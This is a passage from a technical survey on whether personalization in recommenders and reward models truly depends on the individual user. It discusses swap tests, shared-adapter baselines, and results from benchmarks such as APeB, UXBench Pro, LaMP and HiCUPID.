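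The researchers split each score into r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i), where m(i) is the item's average over 4,000 sampled purchase histories and ε(u, i) is what remains for this user. When GRPO compares two items for the same user, the difference in reward is

[m(i) − m(j)] + [ε(u, i) − ε(u, j)].

The difference in averages is the same for every user, so it pushes the model's shared parameters the same way each time the two items are compared. The user-specific differences vary in direction from user to user and probably cancel in part. The experiments are consistent with this. Training on m(i) alone left 32 distinct items ranked first on Beauty, and doubling m(i)'s contribution to the full score cut that number from 837 to 358.

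Subtracting the average, m(i), from the reward restored much of the variety, and dividing the remainder by its spread for each item restored more. On Beauty, subtracting the average lowered the hit rate by 0.3 points. On Sports, both corrections raised the hit rate above that of the uncorrected reward, but not back to its level before reinforcement learning. With the other type of identifier, which gives each item a single token, accuracy ended slightly above its starting level on both datasets with either correction.

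Rescaling each user's scores, as another published method does, did not reliably help, because it leaves the item averages in place. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) corrects for differences between clusters of users whose rewards run high or low. When the task was to pick a user's next film from four, its version of GRPO scored 65.77%, against 63.79% for standard GRPO. Both models saw the user's profile, so the two-point gap measures the effect of the training rule, not the value of knowing the user.

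### What carries over to reward models

Any reward model that learns a user vector needs both controls. The swap penalty is most likely to be inflated when one vector has several roles, such as shifting the score directly and setting weights elsewhere in the model. *CoPL* (2025) describes the closest counterpart to the audited gates, a reward model in which a user vector selects one of several LoRA adapters. The vector enters only through this gate, not as an input token, which removes one source of inflation. The model would still need to be compared with a single shared adapter and with a version that assigns users to adapters at random.

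Reward models can also fail in the opposite way, by learning user vectors that carry no useful information. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that this can happen to VPL because the prompt and response already let the model fit the training choices. Swapping vectors between users then doesn't hurt performance, whether or not the users differ. Their diagnostic reverses every choice in a user's history and checks whether the vector changes. Opposite choices should imply opposite tastes, so an unchanged vector shows that the encoder has failed. On a simple dataset about pets, the vector flipped sign with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model but stayed the same with an 8-billion one. This failure may be why VPL matched the shared model so exactly on Personal-LLM.

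The audit's explanation for its null result depends more on the recommender setting. Zheng and colleagues argue that a watch ratio doesn't show whether the picture or the caption held the viewer. A choice between two chatbot answers doesn't show the reason for it either, but researchers can write answers that differ in one respect, such as length or tone, and a video platform can't easily do that with its uploads. Recommenders also have p_u, which already captures much of what a user likes. A population baseline for chatbot answers has no equivalent, so personalization has more to add there if users disagree. Eldagla and colleagues' decomposition is the closest equivalent of the global weight and the per-user adjustment. Its gain and swap penalty were both about zero, so the mismatch found in the audit did not arise.

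Subtracting averages transfers least well to chatbots. An item's average score in a shop largely tracks its popularity, and its squared correlation with the logarithm of the purchase count was 0.38 on Beauty and 0.67 on Sports. The average score of a chatbot's answer also reflects whether the answer is correct and clear, and a reward without that part would favor answers that suit the user but are wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, keep both parts when they train AI agents. They score general quality and personal preference separately, normalize each, and add them with fixed weights. The reward model's accuracy does not show whether a chatbot trained this way stays personal. That could be measured, much like the count of distinct first items, by giving the trained model the same prompt for many users and checking how often its answers differ in ways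 those users would notice.

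## Tests in which the user's own information clearly helps

Shopping is a better place to look for personal differences than XRec or the news task, because people who type the same search often want different products. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict a purchase from the buyer's earlier behavior on a platform that combines short videos, livestreams and a shop.

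### Predicting purchases from shopping histories

The benchmark has 5,648 shopping sessions, each by a different user. A session starts with a search and ends with a purchase at most 30 minutes later. Yang and colleagues kept only sessions in which the user searched at least twice and looked at nine or more other products in the same category as the one they bought. The products the user viewed but did not buy are the wrong answers, so the model has to choose among products that the same person considered. Each session has about 14 candidates. Each user's history covers the 60 days before the first search and contains 187 interactions on average, including 18 orders.

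For 500 sessions, the researchers kept the search and candidates fixed and changed only the history. The model received no history, the user's own history, or another user's history of the same length. The table shows how often it ranked the purchased product above another candidate.

| Model | Search only | Stranger's history | Own history | Own minus search only | Own minus stranger's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
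| GPT-4.1 | 68.3% | 67.7% | 79.3% | 11.0 points | 11.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 68.1% | 83.1% | 12.3 points | 15.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 68.5% | 79.5% | 10.4 points | 11.0 points |

A stranger's history did little harm here, unlike on the news task, so most of the swap penalty reflects a real gain from the user's own history. The difference may be because these off-the-shelf models were never trained to rely on a history.

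Yang and colleagues matched the stranger's history on length, but they do not describe matching it on product category. This may have given the user's own history an advantage, since the benchmark usually fills the prompt with the user's records from the category of the current search. But category alone can't explain the gain. The search already indicates the category, and at least nine of the roughly 13 wrong answers are in the same category as the purchase, so knowing the category doesn't distinguish the purchase from most of them.

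Without matched histories, the test can't rule out an effect of finer kinds of topic, since the history of another shopper with dry skin might point to the same cream. Histories assembled from other shoppers' most similar records, like the synthetic ones in the news study, would show how much the result depends on the particular user. A model could also simply recognize the purchase, because a user may have viewed the same product or put it in the cart weeks before buying it. The researchers' account of how they built the histories does not mention removing such records. Recognizing a purchase this way is useful to a shop but reveals little about the user's taste.

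The gain is much smaller when the model has to pick the purchase from the whole set. History raised GPT-5.2's top-choice accuracy from 23.8% to 25.6% with the user's early, vague search, and from 33.4% to 37.4% with the last and most specific search before the purchase. Part of the reason is that history often moves the purchase up the ranking without moving it to the top. Even at 83.1% pairwise accuracy, about two of the 13 wrong answers still beat the purchase on average, compared with about four without a history. The models also seem to have had less information for ranking, because the ranking prompt gives only titles and prices, while the pairwise test appears to include details such as materials and ingredients.

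A second swap of users' histories used this top-choice measure. It lowered accuracy from 24.2% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 22.7% to 20.5% for Qwen3. Each figure comes from 500 sessions and has a standard error of nearly two points, so this is much weaker evidence than the pairwise result.

All the users had at least five interactions on each of the previous 30 days. Their purchases also depended on what the platform showed them and had in stock. Even so, the histories seem to contain more information than the models use. In a sample of 100 sessions with vague searches, people's first pick was the purchased product 34% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2.

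### Scrambling the profile that a reward model reads

The APeB experiments contain no reward model, but *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test whether knowing the user changes which chatbot answer is better. The benchmark has 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant. Each comes with a profile that places the user in coarse categories for feedback habits, age, device price, amount of AI use, life stage, region and education. Seven AI assistants answered every request with and without the profile, and the reward model compared the two answers.

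The reward model preferred the answer written without the user's profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it could not see the profile, and still preferred it in 54.8% when it could see the right profile. The 7.7-point drop measures how much the profile changes the reward model's preference between the same two answers. It does not measure user satisfaction, because the users never read the answers.

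Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of the shift, or about 4.4 points, so that part depends on the profile belonging to the right user. The other 3.3 points may reflect a general effect of profile text, if any description of a person leads the reward model to give higher scores to answers that address a person. They may also come from scrambled profiles that are partly correct. In the benchmark, 65.6% of users give little or no feedback and fall into two categories, "silent" and "light". If a scrambled profile takes its entries from a random other user, it will have the right feedback category at least 21% of the time, and often the right age or region too.

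Hong and colleagues ran a placebo test that provides evidence against the general effect. When they replaced the profile with text with no meaningful content, the reward model's accuracy at predicting real choices changed by only 0.1 points. But neither answer in those pairs was written for a profile, so the test is not conclusive.

The real choices are the better evidence that profiles help. They form a set of 800 pairs in which a user had asked for a new answer or had picked one of two. The profile raised the reward model's accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%, close to the 82.7% that human annotators reached. A general-purpose reward model scored 57.4%, so about 20% of the gain over it depends on the profile. Hong and colleagues had sorted the pairs by the reason one answer was better, with 200 pairs for each reason:

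- On pairs that turned on the user's preferred style, accuracy rose by 14 points, from 62.0% to 76.0%.
- On pairs that turned on long-term preferences, it rose by 6 points.
- On pairs that turned on the user's current state or underlying need, it did not change.

Eighteen off-the-shelf language models showed a similar pattern. All of them did better on the style pairs when given the profile, while the average change in each of the other groups was under two points. Because the pairs are split evenly between reasons, the overall gain is hard to generalize to ordinary use, where style may decide more or fewer than a quarter of choices. If whoever sorted the pairs could see the profiles, they may have put the choices that profiles explain best in the style group.

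Profiles of this kind contain group information, and they did better here than demographics did on PRISM. They may be useful because they reveal the user's ability. Changing the user's expertise alone shifted accuracy on the style pairs by 11 points, while changing the region had essentially no effect.

The effect on generated answers varied widely between users. Given the user's profile, the reward model preferred the personalized answer in 62.8% of comparisons for "expressive" users, who give a lot of feedback, and 61.3% for critical users. The figures for lenient, silent and light users were 43.9%, 39.5% and 38.1%. Having the right profile accounted for 66% of the effect for expressive users but only 34% for silent users.

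Differences between tasks were smaller. Personalized answers won most often in creative entertainment (50.2% of comparisons) and least often in professional lookup, such as legal or medical questions (38.8%). They won 50.2% of comparisons at the start of a conversation but only 41.2% once there were earlier turns, probably because those turns had already revealed what the user wanted. Much of the problem is how assistants use a profile. Six of the seven assistants did worse with one for at least three of the five feedback groups, and those that shortened their answers most declined the most. GPT-5.5, which did not consistently shorten its answers, gained in every group.

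Shopping was among the worst subjects for personalized answers, at 37.9%. The contrast with APeB makes sense because two months of purchases reveal much more about which face cream someone will buy than an age band and a type of town do.

### Replacing records with similar ones from other users

Liu and colleagues ran a content-matched control, which APeB lacks, on six LaMP tasks. Their method picks records from a user's past one at a time and stops when the next one would add too little to justify its length. They replaced the chosen records with other users' records that matched on task, subject, relevance to the current request, length and, where available, date. The matching ignored what the other user had done, such as the tag they gave a film or the headline they wrote. The language model that produced the outputs was frozen, so it could not have learned to recognize individual users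 during the experiment.

The likelihood gain in the table is how much adding a profile raises the log-probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) of the user's real output.

| Records in the profile | Quality index | Likelihood gain per token | Share of the own-record gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 100.0 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Matched records from other users | 99.1 | 0.024 | 59% |
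| Random records from other users | 98.5 | 0.012 | 29% |
| Another user's whole profile | 98.0 | 0.005 | 12% |

After the matched replacement, the index falls by less than 1% and the likelihood gain by 41%, mainly because only the gain is zero when there is no profile. The index averages accuracy, rating error and word overlap over the six tasks, and a model does fairly well on these without any history. In another of the paper's experiments, the index was 96.2 with no profile and 98.7 with five retrieved records. The scale varies between experiments, so these scores can't be compared directly with the table, but they suggest that a history adds only a few index points in total, in which case a loss of 0.9 would be a substantial part of the benefit.

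Likelihood is also more sensitive than accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right film tag a probability of 70% with the user's own records and 65% with a stranger's. It picks the right tag both times, so accuracy stays the same, but the likelihood falls. For an output of ten tokens, a gain of 0.041 per token makes the user's exact wording 1.5 times as probable as it is without a profile, and a gain of 0.024 makes it 1.3 times as probable, so the 41% does not indicate a large effect on the text.

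The method's training already rewards records that beat matched replacements, so the test somewhat favors the user's own records. The matching may have the opposite effect, because it covered 87.5% of the chosen records and left out those without three close counterparts among other users, which may be the most personal ones. Taken at face value, the result means that similar records from other users provide more than half of the benefit, but some of it is specific to the user.

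People also compared the method's headlines and rewritten tweets with another method's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the method's outputs in 58.7% of comparisons overall, 60.3–61.3% for consistency with the user's style and 53.7–56.0% for faithfulness to the task. The judges agreed moderately well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.41–0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The wider margin on style fits the idea that the method captures something personal. But the judges compared two methods, so their preferences don't show whether a user's own records help more than a stranger's. Having them also judge outputs written from matched strangers' records would test this directly.

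### A swapped vector and a shared adapter

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, combined a swap test with a population baseline of the same structure. Their system adjusts a language model through a LoRA adapter, which changes each selected weight matrix by the product of two small matrices, B and A. They insert a short list of numbers for each user between the two:

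ΔW = B · diag(z) · A.

Here, diag(z) is a matrix with the user's 16 numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small network computes z from a few of the user's past interactions, while B and A are the same for everyone. If every user had the same z, its numbers could become part of B, leaving an ordinary shared adapter. A shared adapter of the same rank therefore has very nearly the same capacity as the personalized one.

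HiCUPID is a set of conversations in which a good answer depends on what the user revealed earlier. In tests on these conversations, the user's own vector consistently did better than another user's vector, the population's average vector and a shared adapter. Few of the studies in the earlier sections passed both a swap test and a comparison with a shared model. The test users did not appear in training, so the vectors could not have worked as IDs. Moving gradually from one user's vector to another's also shifted performance smoothly from the first user to the second.

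The average vector is a weaker control than the shared adapter because, like a masked history, it removes the user's information from a model that always had it in training. Setting z to zero, which Chen and colleagues also tried, switches off the whole adapter, so the model loses everything the adapter learned about the dataset as well as about the user.

Most of the system's overall improvement probably isn't personal. Word overlap with the reference answers (ROUGE-1) rose from 0.161 for the untrained model to 0.416 after the system had seen one interaction from the user, and was still 0.416 after eight. More interactions should give a better estimate of what the user wants, unless one already reveals nearly everything, so much of the jump likely reflects the usual form of HiCUPID answers, which a shared adapter can also learn. GPT-4.1-mini's rating of how well the content fitted the user,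 on a scale of 1 to 10, rose only from 5.95 to 6.24 between one and eight interactions.

### What the successful tests have in common

In each case, the right answer depends heavily on the person. Shoppers in APeB chose between similar products, and HiCUPID's reference answers draw on what a particular user disclosed. In UXBench Pro, the profile helped with choices that depended on style, but not with those that depended on whether an answer was based on a correct reading of the request.

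The information also has to be relevant to the choice at hand, which seems to matter more than the amount. In APeB, giving the model 240 records instead of 60 slightly lowered its accuracy, and users with the longest histories were no easier to predict than users with the shortest. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, five retrieved records worked better than ten. A record of buying creams for dry skin is directly relevant to the next cream purchase, but a PRISM participant's earlier choices may concern subjects unrelated to the new question.

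The choice of alternatives also matters. Given the vague search, GPT-5.2 picked the user's purchase 25.6% of the time when the alternatives were products that user had considered, and 95.9% of the time when Yang and colleagues replaced them with random products. With random alternatives, better use of the history could improve accuracy by only about four points.
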